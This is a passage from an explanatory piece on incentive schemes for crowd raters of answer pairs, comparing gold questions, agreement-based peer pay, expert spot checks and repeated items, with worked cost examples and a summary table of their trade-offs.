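Raters have other ways to recognise gold questions. If the requester reuses a small set, raters can compare notes and spot the repeated items. The paper cites a 2018 study by Checco and others that describes an attack on gold questions in crowdsourcing. The paper's selection method also creates a clue, since the gold questions are the pairs where one answer is most clearly better. Ana could skim every pair, choose the better answer when it is obvious and click at random when it isn't. She would do well on the gold questions but contribute nothing on the close pairs, where the requester most needs human judgement.

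A reward model that favours long answers would also weaken the gold questions. If the longer answer is correct in 80 per cent of them, a rater who always picks the longer answer scores 80 per cent without reading. The requester can prevent this by choosing equal numbers of gold questions with longer and shorter correct answers.

### Could trusted checks replace agreement pay?

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that a requester who can check some answers should stop paying for agreement altogether. Their example is students grading each other's essays. Every grader can see an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance.

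No payment rule based only on raters' reports can guarantee that honest work is the best-paid equilibrium, unless the requester knows in advance how raters' honest impressions are distributed. Two tasks can produce exactly the same pattern of reports, one because raters read carefully and the other because they all notice the same obvious feature. The reports match, so the payments do too, but raters who rely on the obvious feature do less work. Recording choices as "longer" and "shorter" helps only when that feature is length.

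Their alternative is to compare a random share of the answers with a trusted evaluator's and pay a flat amount for the rest. Suppose the evaluator is an expert who agrees with careful raters 73 per cent of the time, and Ana earns $10 for each checked label that matches the expert's. If she would otherwise guess and match half the time, reading raises her expected bonus on a checked pair by (0.73 − 0.50) × $10 = $2.30. Reading takes 30 cents' worth of effort, so the requester has to check at least 13 per cent of pairs. If Ana could instead use the length rule and match the expert 62 per cent of the time, reading would add only $1.10, and the requester would have to check 27 per cent. Ana's pay doesn't depend on the other raters' answers, so she gains nothing by coordinating with them on a shortcut.

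Keeping the agreement bonus for unchecked pairs makes honest work harder to sustain. Suppose those pairs pay 2 dollars for matching a co-worker, and all raters choose the longer answer, which is no better than the shorter one. A rater who starts reading loses half of her matches, or one dollar per unchecked pair, so the checks have to make up for this loss as well as for her effort. Checking 13 per cent of pairs is not enough to do this. Honest work by everyone pays more than the shared shortcut only if the requester checks about 30 per cent of pairs, and the shortcut remains an equilibrium until she checks about 39 per cent. Gao and colleagues prove that adding agreement pay never reduces the number of checks needed to make honest work the best-paid equilibrium, for all the peer-prediction rules they considered that need no advance knowledge of raters' impressions. For the rules that also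 ask raters to predict others' answers, the proof requires a condition on the scoring formula.

The result holds only if raters don't know which pairs the requester will check and reading a checked pair is worth their effort. The trusted evaluator may make mistakes but must not be biased. Gao and colleagues also count checks but not payments, which is reasonable for grades or points but not for dollars. As with duplicated pairs, a bonus ten times as large lets the requester check a tenth as many pairs. The expected bonus stays at 95 cents per label, as under the peer rule, but pay becomes much less predictable.

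*Spot Check Equivalence* measures a peer-prediction scheme by the share of items the requester would have to check to motivate raters equally well for the same money. A score of 1 means the scheme is as good as checking every item, and 0 means it is no better than paying people at random. The paper cites simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck in which some peer-prediction schemes were competitive with checking 20 per cent of items, provided that raters were already making a fairly high effort. If an expert label costs 5 dollars, a scheme of that quality saves the requester about a dollar per label.

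*Spot Check Equivalence* presents its analysis as refuting, or at least qualifying, the claim that peer prediction makes things worse. In my reading of its assumptions, the analysis qualifies that claim only for requesters who have no reason to fear that raters will coordinate.

 

*Spot Check Equivalence* examines how cheaply a scheme keeps honest raters working. It assumes that raters truthfully report what they saw and choose only how much effort to make, so a shared habit of choosing the longer answer can't arise in its model. Gao and colleagues study how to stop raters from settling on such a habit.

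Gao and colleagues report that a peer-grading system with trusted checks worked effectively over three years of a large class. Teaching assistants can grade an essay by the standards of the course, whereas an unbiased evaluator of preference pairs would have to represent the population's tastes, which one expert can't do. Trusted checks remove the reward for coordinating with co-workers, but a rater who knows that her taste differs from the expert's still earns more by hiding it.

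### Choosing between the checks

| Compared with | Extra cost | Needs a correct answer | Exposure to coordination and shortcuts | Rater with an unusual but stable taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A co-worker's answer | A second rater's label | No | High if co-workers use the same shortcut | Loses pay |
| An expert's answer | The expert's time | No, but the expert's taste becomes the standard | Low, unless a shortcut predicts the expert's choice | Loses pay where she differs from the expert |
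| Her own earlier answer | A second label from the same rater | No | No coordination needed, since any fixed rule passes | Keeps full pay |
| A gold answer | Finding and replacing the questions | Yes | Raters can share or recognise the questions | Keeps most of her pay if nearly everyone accepts the answers |

A requester who wants to record differing tastes has good reason to combine repeats with gold questions. A rater who always picks the longer answer passes every repeat, but only half of the gold questions if the longer answer is correct in half of them. A rater who sincerely prefers short answers should pass both. The combination still misses a rater who picks the better answer when it is obvious and the longer one otherwise. Expert labels on ordinary pairs could identify her, but this takes many labels where opinion is divided. On pairs that split careful readers 60/40, a careful rater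 matches a careful expert 52 per cent of the time, and one who picks the longer answer matches 50 per cent of the time. It would take about 4,100 checks to tell them apart.
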